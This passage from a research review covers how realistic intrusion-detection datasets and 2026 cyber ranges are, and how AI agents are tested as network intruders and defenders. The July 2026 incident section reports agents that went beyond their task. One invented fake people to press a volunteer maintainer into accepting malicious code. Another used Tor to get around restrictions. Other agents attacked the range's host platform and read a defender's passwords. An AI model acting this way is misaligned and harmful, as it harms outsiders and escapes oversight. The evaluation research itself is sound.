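|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.11 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.77 | 2.46 | 4.78 |
| Average absolute deviation | 0.84 | 2.18 | 3.62 |

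The average absolute deviation is the average distance between a count and the mean, so a few extreme values affect it less than they affect the standard deviation. If packets arrived independently at the replayed attack's average rate, the standard deviation would be √4.11, or about 2.0. The measured value is more than twice that, so the packets came in clumps. Hussain and colleagues attribute the variation to the attackers' different hardware, other programs running on their machines, and the different network paths the packets took.

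They chose this recording because its rate varied least among the three attacks in their dataset, so a typical real attack may differ even more from a constant stream. They argue that an IDS could easily detect the regular attack and miss the real one, but they did not test this with an IDS. The study also compares attacks rather than background traffic, although a constant-rate background generator would have the same weakness.

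### LegoTG and realism for a purpose

Whether timing within a millisecond matters depends on the detector. An IDS that counts packets per minute would treat all three attacks alike. ISI built its traffic generator, LegoTG, on the premise that realism depends on the experiment. DeterLab's *Generating Traffic with LegoTG* explains that users therefore have to define it themselves. An ISI technical report criticises other generators for having a fixed "blueprint", meaning a set of traffic features and models that users cannot easily change. LegoTG splits the work into separate blocks, such as extracting a model from a recording, sending packets and adding delays, and the user combines them in a configuration file.

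Bartlett and Mirkovic (2015), in *Expressing Different Traffic Models Using The LegoTG Framework*, showed how much the choice of model can matter. They tested pathload and pathchirp, two tools that estimate how much capacity is free on a network link, against four kinds of background traffic. One was a constant stream. The other three came from the same minute of traffic, recorded on a link between Japan and the United States:

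- Swing measures the sizes of requests and responses and the pauses between them, then draws new values at random.
- TwoSew repeats the recorded sequence of sending and waiting on each TCP connection.
- The combined version adds the remaining recorded packets, mostly UDP, to the TwoSew traffic. (UDP is a simpler protocol that sends data without first opening a connection.)

Both tools were close to the true capacity when the constant stream filled 30% or 50% of the link. They were less accurate with Swing than with the constant stream at every level of load. At 70% load, they did slightly worse with TwoSew than with Swing. But when Bartlett and Mirkovic added the remaining packets, pathload overestimated the free capacity much less. Pathload's apparent accuracy therefore depended on which model a researcher used.

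TwoSew alone averaged 191 megabits per second, compared with 385 for the combined version, so TwoSew alone left out about half of the traffic. A model can reproduce the connections it covers very closely and still omit much of the network's traffic. Bartlett and Mirkovic ran only five trials per setting and did not test an intrusion detector, so the effect on false alarms may differ in size.

Defining realism by purpose, like the similar proposal by Haines and colleagues, works only if users know which features the detector examines. Even the developer of a machine-learning detector may not know this, so the safest course in that case is to compare false alarms directly.

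### The 2009 DARPA data

LegoTG users can change the traffic for each experiment, but the traffic in a public dataset is fixed. DARPA's 2009 intrusion detection dataset contains synthetic traffic between a large local network and the internet. For *DARPA-2009 Intrusion Detection Dataset Report*, Gharaibeh and Papadopoulos worked out the network's layout from the recordings because they had no information about how the traffic was generated.

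| | 1999 dataset | 2009 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five weeks | Ten days |
| Traffic crossing to and from the internet | About 411 megabytes a day | About 620 gigabytes a day |
| Attack-free training period | Two weeks | None |
| Recording points | Inside and outside the local network | Outside only |

The 2009 data have about 1,500 times as much traffic per day and many more addresses. Gharaibeh and Papadopoulos counted over 21,000 local addresses and about 53,000 outside ones. These figures are not comparable with Mahoney and Chan's 29 clients, because most of the 2009 web traffic came from local machines contacting outside servers, and some of the outside addresses belonged to attackers. The recording point was outside the local network, so the data don't show an intruder moving from one local machine to another. The data also have no attack-free days for training an anomaly detector.

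Gharaibeh and Papadopoulos knew of the artifacts in the 1999 data but left it to future work to check whether the 2009 data had the same faults.

Their packet counts do suggest one problem, because traffic did not fall at the weekend. From the second day to the ninth, the daily number of TCP packets stayed between 839 million and 854 million, a range of less than 2%, even though 7 and 8 November were a Saturday and a Sunday. An office would normally be much quieter on those days. The dataset's makers may have had another kind of network in mind, but a detector could not learn weekly habits from this traffic.

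### Faulty flows and labels in CICIDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity released CICIDS2017 to correct the weaknesses of older datasets. Its synthetic users are software agents trained on recordings of real people's network activity. The institute converted the traffic into about 2.8 million flows, records that each summarise a connection with around 80 features, such as duration and packet sizes. The paper that introduced this dataset and its 2018 successor had received 3,264 citations by March 2024.

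Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, read the source code of the program that built the flows and inspected the recorded packets by hand. They found three main faults:

- The program ended a flow too early. Each side of a TCP connection sends a FIN packet when it has finished sending data, but the program stopped at the first one. The leftover packets became separate, meaningless flows, which made up 25.9% of the dataset.
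- The labels depended only on addresses and times. Any flow between an attacker and a victim during an attack counted as malicious, even if the connection had failed and carried no data.
- One denial-of-service tool, Hulk, did not work as intended. It was supposed to keep the server's connections open, but this version asked the server to close them.

Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows and relabelled the failed attacks. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the original and corrected data. The table shows some of the F1 scores.

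| Attack class | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Weighted average of all classes | | | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Benign traffic and the largest attack classes dominate the weighted average, so it did not change. Anyone who reported only that average would have missed the problem. The scores for the rarest attacks are unreliable because the test set held only about a quarter of the flows.

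The botnet result shows why a higher score does not prove that a detector is better. About two thirds of the infected machines' attempts to contact their controller had failed, and the classifier had learned to recognise the resulting reset packets. After the correction, the absence of reset packets became an important clue, but this too reflects how the connection ended and may have little to do with botnets.

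Engelen and colleagues also found flow errors in the 2018 successor, and Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) extended the audit to both datasets in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, a November 2026 study, began with corrected data and removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. This left only 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with 159,023 in the version that Engelen and colleagues tested. If a researcher splits data at random without removing duplicates, copies of the same flow end up in both the training and test sets, and the classifier can score well by memorising them.

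These audits checked whether the flows and labels were correct. They did not compare the benign traffic with traffic from a real network, so even the corrected data have not passed any of the four tests of realism.

### Single features that give attacks away

*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) examined seven synthetic datasets with more than 65 kinds of attack. "Smell" is programmers' slang for a sign of possible bad design. The researchers grouped similar flows, traced an example from each group back to the recorded packets and worked out what had produced it. They also trained classifiers on one feature at a time. If a classifier can identify an attack almost perfectly from a feature that has nothing to do with it, the feature is probably an artifact.

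The TTL problem from the DARPA data reappeared in UNSW-NB15, a 2015 dataset. Its makers produced the attacks with a hardware traffic generator and the benign traffic on a cyber range. TTL values and protocol alone could separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy. Flood and colleagues think this was because TTL values reflected the operating system, and the attacked machines ran a different mix of operating systems from the machines that received benign traffic.

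In CICIDS2017, all the web-based denial-of-service attacks requested the same small page, while benign users visited larger ones. About 97% of the responses to these attacks were within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that never occurred in the benign flows. LUCID, a neural network that uses 100 values per flow, had an F1 score of 0.997 on this data. A random forest with only three features, two of them total sizes, had the same score. It is therefore impossible to tell from this dataset whether LUCID's more elaborate design would help on a real network.

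A third example is the Hulk attack, which appears in both the 2017 and 2018 datasets. A classifier that used only the initial TCP window size identified the attack almost perfectly in the 2018 data, but one using the same feature missed every Hulk flow in the 2017 data. A feature that reflected a real property of the attack should have worked in both datasets.

Flood and colleagues also repeated an experiment with CADE, a system that detects when traffic no longer resembles its training data. In each run, CADE was trained on benign traffic and two kinds of attack from the 2018 dataset, then had to detect a third kind. The original experiment included the time of each flow as a feature, although the attacks took place in short periods. The table shows F1 scores.

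| Unseen attack | Original data, with time | Corrected data, with time | Original data, without time | Corrected data, without time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Hulk | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Flood and colleagues write that performance is "severely degraded" in every set-up except the original one, but their figures are more mixed. When it was not given the time, CADE still recognised Hulk and infiltration attacks almost perfectly on the corrected data. It failed completely on SSH password guessing, where its original success had depended on wrong labels and the time. Correcting a dataset can therefore raise one score and sharply lower another, and researchers cannot predict the result without rerunning the experiment.

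Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers that used these datasets and found that almost none had examined the recorded packets. The automatic checks are sometimes wrong. One, which flags ordinary background services labelled as attacks, was wrong about 20% of the time on a dataset that had real malicious traffic on the ports those services use.

Varying the conditions of an attack can make its flows less alike. Flood and colleagues generated new denial-of-service traffic with 60 combinations of page size and attacker bandwidth. In the most uniform group of flows, the share of nearly identical pairs fell from 98% for the original Hulk attack to 62% for the new traffic.

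### Newer audits and host logs

Most of these datasets contain only network traffic. DARPA's 2019 Operationally Transparent Cyber (OpTC) dataset also has host logs. Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) describe it as nine days of activity on 1,000 Windows 10 computers and some servers, with three attacks in the last three days. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *OpTC*, the benign activity is synthetic and the release includes data for only 500 machines.

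DARPA's *Operationally Transparent Cyber (OpTC)* gives the main goal as finding out whether its monitoring technology could scale to 1,000 computers and still detect attacks, so OpTC was not planned mainly as a benchmark. Majorczyk and colleagues found errors in the data, tested how their corrections and new labels affected three detectors, and released a corrected version in 2026. They also note that the benign activity is undocumented. Researchers cannot learn from the corrected logs which jobs the synthetic users were meant to represent, so it is hard to choose a real office for comparison.

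This neglect of benign activity is common. Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025) observe in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs* that researchers typically consider only whether the attacks are realistic, although attacks make up a small percentage of the logs.

Audits from 2026 have found more faults of the kinds Engelen and Flood described. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports artifacts tied to addresses and times in a recent dataset of internet-connected devices. *X-WAD* (2026) used explanations of a detector's decisions to examine SR-BH2020, a dataset of web requests, and found that about 13.8% of it was mislabelled. The errors had contaminated the training data and worsened detection. After relabelling and retraining, the detector's error on normal requests varied more, which the paper interprets as a sign that the detector had stopped memorising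 them. The researchers checked only some of the new labels by hand and warn that the corrections may increase false alarms.

Results on public data may also not hold on another network. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which a detector trained on a public dataset did worse against attacks emulated in a separate test network.

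### Private real traffic or unproven synthetic traffic

Real traffic is private and poorly labelled, and anonymising it can make it much less useful. Cisco Talos' *Introducing EvidenceForge*, which presents the company's own synthetic log generator, says that some public datasets are so heavily anonymised that they no longer resemble the original logs.

The audits show that synthetic traffic, though easy to share, needs careful labeling. Labeling traffic by address and time period marks failed connections and background services as attacks. *SoK* (2026), an audit of 13 encrypted traffic datasets, found a similar problem with labels that flows inherit from a larger unit. It introduces VisitTrace, a collection that links each website visit to its requests, connections and flows so that other researchers can verify every label.

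A dataset can have good labels and still contain unrealistic benign activity. Lamp and colleagues kept their university's data on one storage cluster, disguised the addresses and deleted the contents, but they could still publish scores for synthetic users. The owner of a private network could likewise publish false-alarm counts for each detector rule without releasing its traffic. Lincoln Laboratory could have done this with the Air Force's traffic.

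## Do current tests of AI intruders include users and defenders?

In the public datasets, people chose and launched the attacks. Laboratories now also use emulated networks to test how far an AI agent can get by itself. Such an agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, often for hours at a time. During 2026 the leading test networks gained stronger defences, and one project added AI defenders. Published descriptions of these networks include much less about employees.

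### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built The Last Ones to imitate a small company's network. An agent has to complete 32 steps, from surveying the machines to taking control of the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 runs a month later. With only ten runs each, chance could easily explain the difference between the two versions. But the newer one also completed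 Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs. No model had done so before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools. Agents were not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts, so they had no reason to work quietly and could scan every machine at full speed or try one password after another. Noisy behavior on such a network therefore does not show that a model would be noisy elsewhere, and any quiet behavior would be accidental. AISI concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual computers, and real-time incident response.

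Neither that plan nor AISI's list of differences between its ranges and real networks mentions employees. The security company SpecterOps, which helped design and build the ranges, advertises "production-like conditions with known completion paths" on its product page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The page describes size and complexity but doesn't mention users or defenders. A known path makes scoring easier because an evaluator can count how many steps an agent has completed. It also means that the designers built a way into the network and knew it would work.

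### Zero Energy

AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, had no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range so far. It imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, again with SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

The network has three separate groups of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate work, management and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of its protections: administrators work from a dedicated computer, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and the machines run endpoint protection software, which blocks or reports suspicious programs. An agent starts with a connection to the network but no account on it, and has to gain administrative control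 of the research group's Windows systems.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the quickest run as 5 hours and 18 minutes. The medians for GPT-6.2 Astra were 15.4 hours and $168 of model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

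Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would complete twelve runs in a row only about 5% of the time. The runs are weaker evidence that the model would succeed on other networks, because they all used the same one.

AISI's technical report on the range lists many caveats, which Zorz summarises. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but there was no SOC, and no person or AI responded to incidents. The network was small, with no cloud identity services, no real users and no "legacy clutter" (the old machines, forgotten accounts and outdated software that pile up in a working organisation). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also switched off a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials, because it did not work well on the range's virtual machines.

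A test with "no real users" may still have had software that imitated them. Zorz's summary doesn't mention synthetic users or say how many alerts the endpoint protection raised. That count would be easy to publish and would at least show whether the agents had triggered any alerts, though not whether an analyst would have noticed them.

The caveats affect the test's difficulty in different directions. The test was easier without a SOC, which would have had more than 15 hours to spot the intruder in a median run. The lack of clutter probably made it harder, because a forgotten server with an old password is often the simplest way in. The lack of employees could have had either effect. Employees help an intruder by choosing weak passwords, leaving files in shared folders and opening attachments, but they also call the help desk when something looks wrong, as the simulated office workers did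 in the experiment by Blythe and colleagues.

A mistake in the router's settings helped the agents by letting them reach protected internal services without first taking over a machine on the network's edge. Real routers can be misconfigured too, so this does not invalidate the result. But the range was easier to enter than AISI intended, and the success rate on the intended version is unknown.

### Ranges with AI defenders

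Neither AISI range had active defenders. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), from the security company Alias Robotics and the range provider CYBER RANGES, added AI agents as defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They first ran an AI attacker against undefended networks, then repeated the attack with a defender at work. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on an organisation's own hardware.

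The researchers used two kinds of network. On MHBench, an open-source platform, each run lasted 60 minutes and the attacker tried to collect "flags", pieces of data placed on the machines. Defenders guarded either one machine or all of them. CYBER RANGES supplied two private exercises from its commercial library, one modelled on a technology company and the other on a healthcare provider and a government agency. In these exercises, the researchers counted the machines the attacker fully controlled.

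The defenders had large advantages. On the CYBER RANGES networks, they received a full description of the network, every administrator password, access to the monitoring software and a 30-minute head start, while the attacker received a few addresses.

| Network and defence | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines, one defended | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
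| MHBench, 6 machines, all defended | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| MHBench, 30 machines, one defended | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 | 18 to 20 |
| MHBench, 30 machines, all defended | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines | 6 | 11 |
| Healthcare provider and agency | All 15 machines | 0 | 0 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise this by saying that defenders reduced attacker success to between 0% and 55%. That range leaves out the weaker defences. An attacker who collects 20 of 30 flags has a 67% success rate, and several results in the table are at least that high. The 55% apparently comes from the technology company, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. Even in that run, the attacker gained control of the company's whole directory of accounts.

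The paper's measure of defensive success is similarly flawed because it counts every flag the attacker failed to collect as a success for the defender, even though the attacker missed ten flags on the larger MHBench network with no defender present. A defender on one database machine therefore scored 33%, although the attacker collected as many flags as it had without a defender.

#### How many runs support the comparison?

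The CYBER RANGES networks had only four defended runs, one for each pairing of exercise and defender. For MHBench, the paper's comparison gives one result per combination. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes vary between runs and that a proper evaluation would need statistics.

Results varied even without a defender. On the technology company's network, the attacker took over 11 machines in one undefended session and 6 in another, where crashing workstations hindered it. It also took over 6 in the defended session. The defender slowed the attacker down, from about four hours to twelve, but with so few sessions it is hard to say how much of the drop from 11 machines to 6 the defender caused.

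Differences in running time also affect the comparison in the other exercise. Without opposition, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over both organisations. Three of those sessions, lasting between 4 and 11 hours, ended with 3, 8 and 3 machines compromised. The two defended runs lasted under seven hours and under five. The researchers stopped them because the attacker had stalled, so more time might not have helped, but the fair comparison is between zero machines in the defended runs and perhaps three to eight in an undefended session of similar length.

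In one of those two runs, the alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the organisations' firewalls, watched the wrong part of the network, and never detected the attacker. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, which were in place before the run began, kept the attacker out.

#### Defending a network that nobody uses

The technology company's network had a mail server, three Windows workstations and 22 user accounts. Both exercises contained traces of an earlier break-in for the defender to find. But the description of the networks mentions no synthetic users logging in to those accounts and working.

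This changed the results in at least two places. On the larger MHBench network, the defenders that stopped the attacker completely used firewall rules that made every server unreachable, yet they received a perfect score. A company that did this would have halted its own business. A few synthetic users trying to open a web page would have revealed the failure within minutes, and an evaluator could then have deducted points for each task they could not finish, much as Blythe and colleagues counted completed spreadsheets.

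The lack of users also hurt the attacker. In the run against alias2-mini on the healthcare and government networks, the attacker sent 21 phishing emails, but there were no users to open them. The test therefore could not measure how many employees the emails would have fooled.

The tests also leave out false alarms. On the technology company's network, alias2-mini noticed suspicious connections from one part of the network after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours to detect the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call this a tenfold improvement in speed. But according to their list of defensive actions, the resulting block cut off Wazuh agents, which are part of the range's own monitoring software. The defender may therefore have mistaken harmless traffic for an attack and been credited with detecting it quickly. A defender that suspects everything will always be fast,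 and nobody measured how often either defender raised false alarms.

The attackers were easy to find. Their instructions told them to move slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but there was no normal traffic, and they scanned ports and guessed passwords at a high rate. In one run, the monitoring software raised 4,157 alerts in the 32 minutes before the defender reacted. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept that such conspicuous attacks probably make the defenders look better than they would against a careful intruder.

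### Success rates without a measure of stealth

| Test | Security tools | Who responds to alerts | Employees at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | None | Nobody | Not mentioned |
| Zero Energy | Automated endpoint protection | Nobody | No real users |
| MHBench with defenders | Monitoring by the defender | An AI agent | None described |
| CYBER RANGES with defenders | Monitoring software on most machines | An AI agent | None described |

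The results are good evidence of what the models can do. In April 2026 the best model took over a weakly defended network in fewer than a third of its runs. By November two models could take over a hardened network every time, without help or a planted route. Detection has no bearing on whether an agent can find a weakness, build a tool to exploit it and keep working for 15 hours. AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results, so the tests may understate the models' abilities in some respects. According to Constantin, AISI said the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

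The AISI ranges had no defenders, so a high success rate on them does not show that the intruder could avoid detection. Suppose that a run on Zero Energy sets off 40 alerts in 15.4 hours. On an empty network, those would be nearly all the alerts. During the same run at a company whose tools raise 1,000 false alarms a day, there would be about 640 other alerts, and only about 6% of the total would come from the intruder. Whether the company's analysts would find the intruder depends on how they sort their alerts, which none of the tests examined.

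Skill at breaking in and skill at staying hidden may also improve at different rates. The AI security company Irregular tested OpenAI's models on each separately. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, up from 51%. A rising score on a range without defenders is therefore a poor guide to performance on the evasion tasks.

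### The July 2026 incident

Building a realistic office takes a lot of work, so evaluators might want to connect the range to the internet, which already has real websites, software and people. In August 2026, AISI disclosed what happened when agents in one of its tests had such a connection.

The test compared an old range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had allowed internet access, mainly so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions that went beyond the task, some aimed at real people, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

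In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI had given the agents the connection, so they did not break out of their test environment. No one had told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its limits. AISI does not think the prompt fully explains the behavior, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with the right instructions. It could not tell when, or how far, the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

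XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI later disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If awareness explains the improvement, realism matters for judging a model's conduct as well as its stealth, and a company with no employees could be one of the clues that reveal a test.

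#### Real people as background

The volunteer who refused the code was, in effect, a defender in AISI's experiment without having agreed to take part. Lincoln Laboratory faced the same problem in the 1990s. It dropped the idea of attacking a working Air Force network because no commander would want it, whereas nobody has a commander's authority over the internet.

Live internet access also makes the measurements less reliable. One agent left public messages on the software-sharing site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. Those runs were no longer independent, so evaluators can't count the ten as separate evidence of how often a model does this. Evaluators can restore a virtual machine between runs, but they can't reset GitHub. Agents can also look up published answers. On a commercial training network, an agent tested by Mayoral-Vilches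 and colleagues appeared to collect 19 of 27 flags, but it had looked up other people's solutions online, and the researchers could verify only 14.

The incident did include one real test of detection. AISI's security team caught the agent because it sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The alert came on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, from general monitoring that was not designed to watch tests. We can't tell from one case how often such monitoring works, but this one shows that using Tor to hide from a website can expose an agent to the organisation whose network it is using.

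AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations around 1 October. By then it had tightened internet access, added monitoring during each test and reviewed its test design. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that two weeks later, US agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance on securing such test environments.

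#### Substitutes for the live internet

AISI also ran a test, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), in which language models simulated the whole environment, including the response to every action, so nothing the agent did could affect anyone. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. This method is a safe way to study what an agent will attempt, but it cannot measure detection by an IDS, because a simulated server sends no packets and writes no logs of its own.

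Researchers can also test AI intruders on a real network if its owner agrees. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention ARTEMIS, a system of several agents that tested the security of a university network with 8,000 machines and did better than nine of ten human participants. Such a network has real staff and students, and could have a real security team. But it also has the usual drawbacks of real traffic, and researchers can't repeat a test under the same conditions.

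An isolated range with synthetic users avoids most of these problems. Copied websites like Lincoln's, or pages that GHOSTS generates, could replace the real ones. A local store of tools would meet AISI's stated need for the connection. Synthetic employees could open the phishing emails, and a synthetic maintainer could review the code, although their decisions would reflect the assumptions about people built into their programming or language models.

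Even an isolated range needs to protect the systems that run it. When defenders blocked them, some of the attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* targeted the platform that hosted the range and the defender's own computer. In one run the attacker and the defender shared a machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained the administrator passwords. The researchers had to put the two on separate machines. Software that controls synthetic users will need the same protection, or an agent may find the list of which employees are real.

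## When can a stealth score for an AI intruder be trusted?

Tests like AISI's measure how far an intruder gets. Two works from 2026 try to score how well AI intruders avoid detection. One has language models judge the intruder's transcript, and the other times how long an AI defender takes to react. Neither describes any benign activity on its test systems.

### Judging stealth from a transcript

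*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) is based on 11 real incidents in which AI agents were careless while looking for security flaws in companies' systems. In one incident, an agent put a secret key it had found into an uploaded file, so the key ended up in the target's own logs. Dawson and Wood turned these incidents into 14 small web applications, each with a flaw that an agent can demonstrate either carefully or recklessly.

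Eight models attempted the tasks with instructions to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions did not mention stealth, so the results reflect the models' default behaviour rather than how stealthy they could be. Three language models then read each transcript and voted on whether the agent had broken the task's rules, which cover actions such as leaking credentials, damaging data, setting off defences and making unnecessary requests.

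The agents solved the task in 527 of 771 runs. The judges passed 338 of those runs (44% of all runs) and failed the other 189 (25%). For each model, the table shows the share of runs that it solved and the judges passed, first as published and then recalculated with all 14 tasks weighted equally.

| Model | Runs | Solved and passed, as published | Solved and passed, tasks weighted equally | Solved but failed |
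|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 54% | 45% | 27% |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 53% | 44% | 39% |
| GLM 5.2 | 119 | 50% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 112 | 41% | 35% | 24% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70 | 40% | 40% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 36% | 36% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 35% | 34% | 29% |
| Trinity Large | 115 | 35% | 30% | 6% |

The two versions differ because some models ran the easier tasks more often. Opus 4.8 ran each task it passed at least once ten times, but ran each task it never passed only five to nine times. Nemotron ran every task five times. Weighting the tasks equally cuts Opus's lead over Nemotron from 14 percentage points to 5. The choice of tasks matters even more. Every model passed every run of one task and failed every run of four others.

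The judges were unanimous on 88% of the transcripts. Dawson and Wood point out that this measures consistency, not accuracy, and all three judges were also among the models under test. The test software may also have made agents look careless, because it stopped any command after 30 seconds, while some applications asked clients to wait 60 seconds before trying again. The careful solution did not require waiting, but an agent that had tried another approach could not easily wait as asked.

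A larger problem is what the judges mean by stealth. In one task, Trinity Large proved that it could change a list of users by adding a single test account, and the judges gave it a perfect score of 1. GPT-5.6 Sol changed the five existing accounts and then deleted them all, and scored 0. Sol did more damage, but many organisations monitor account creation, so Trinity's action might also have raised an alert.

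StealthBench used no intrusion detector, so it cannot settle this question. Dawson and Wood leave comparisons with real detection software and human experts to future work. McHugh warned in 2000 that evaluators could label patterns found in ordinary traffic "stealthy", and StealthBench's label also depends on its designers' rules. Its scores are useful evidence of how carefully an agent treats other people's systems, but they do not estimate the agent's chance of being caught.

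### Timing an AI defender

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) did use real sensors. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five known threat groups as described in MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The networks were the technology company and the pair of organisations from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, and an AI defender again had a 30-minute head start. The defender could read alerts and logs from two real monitoring programs, Wazuh and Velociraptor.

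The researchers measured stealth as the time from the intruder's first action to the defender's first alert or response. There were 20 runs, one for each combination of group, network and defender.

| Imitated group | Company, Opus 4.6 defends | Company, alias2-mini defends | Two organisations, Opus 4.6 defends | Two organisations, alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 30 min | 8 min | 90 min | No measurement |
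| APT29 | 2 h 1 min | 35 min | 35 min | 16 min |
| APT41 | 21 min | Never | 23 min | Never |
| APT44 | 49 min | 2 h | 10 min | No measurement |
| Lazarus | Never | Never | 14 min | No measurement |

The table includes four runs in which the defender never noticed the intruder, although the count in the paper's text is three. Network scans and failed logins caused most detections. Balassone and colleagues saw none of the traditional concealment methods that several of the real groups are known for.

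The results for APT41 show how much the score depends on the defender. Opus 4.6 detected this intruder within 23 minutes on both networks, while alias2-mini detected it on neither. In one of the runs that alias2-mini missed, the intruder made over 80,000 password guesses, so it received a perfect stealth score without being stealthy in any useful sense. Each combination was also run only once, so chance may explain many of the differences between groups.

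Detection time also predicted damage poorly. The fastest detection came after 8 minutes, in a run where the intruder went on to take over 12 machines, while the intruder that made 80,000 guesses took over none.

Like *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the study did not measure false alarms. Balassone and colleagues describe some of the intruders' commands as indistinguishable from legitimate administration. They could not test that claim because no administrators were working on the network to produce legitimate commands for comparison.

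### One intruder and three numbers of alerts

A short calculation shows how far background activity alone can change a stealth score. An intruder causes 10 alerts in a day, and an analyst has time to review 50 alerts, chosen at random. Assume that the analyst recognises the intrusion on seeing any one of the ten. If there are N alerts in total, the probability of catching the intruder is

P = 1 − C(N − 10, 50) / C(N, 50)

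where N is at least 60 and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With fewer alerts than that, the analyst is certain to see at least one of the intruder's.

| Alerts in total | Intruder's alerts reviewed, on average | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 500 | 1 | about 65% |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |

With 500 alerts, each one has a 10% chance of review, so the chance that none of the ten is reviewed is roughly 0.9^10, or 35%. The intruder behaves the same way in each case, but an evaluator would call it easy to catch on a silent network and stealthy on one with 5,000 alerts a day.

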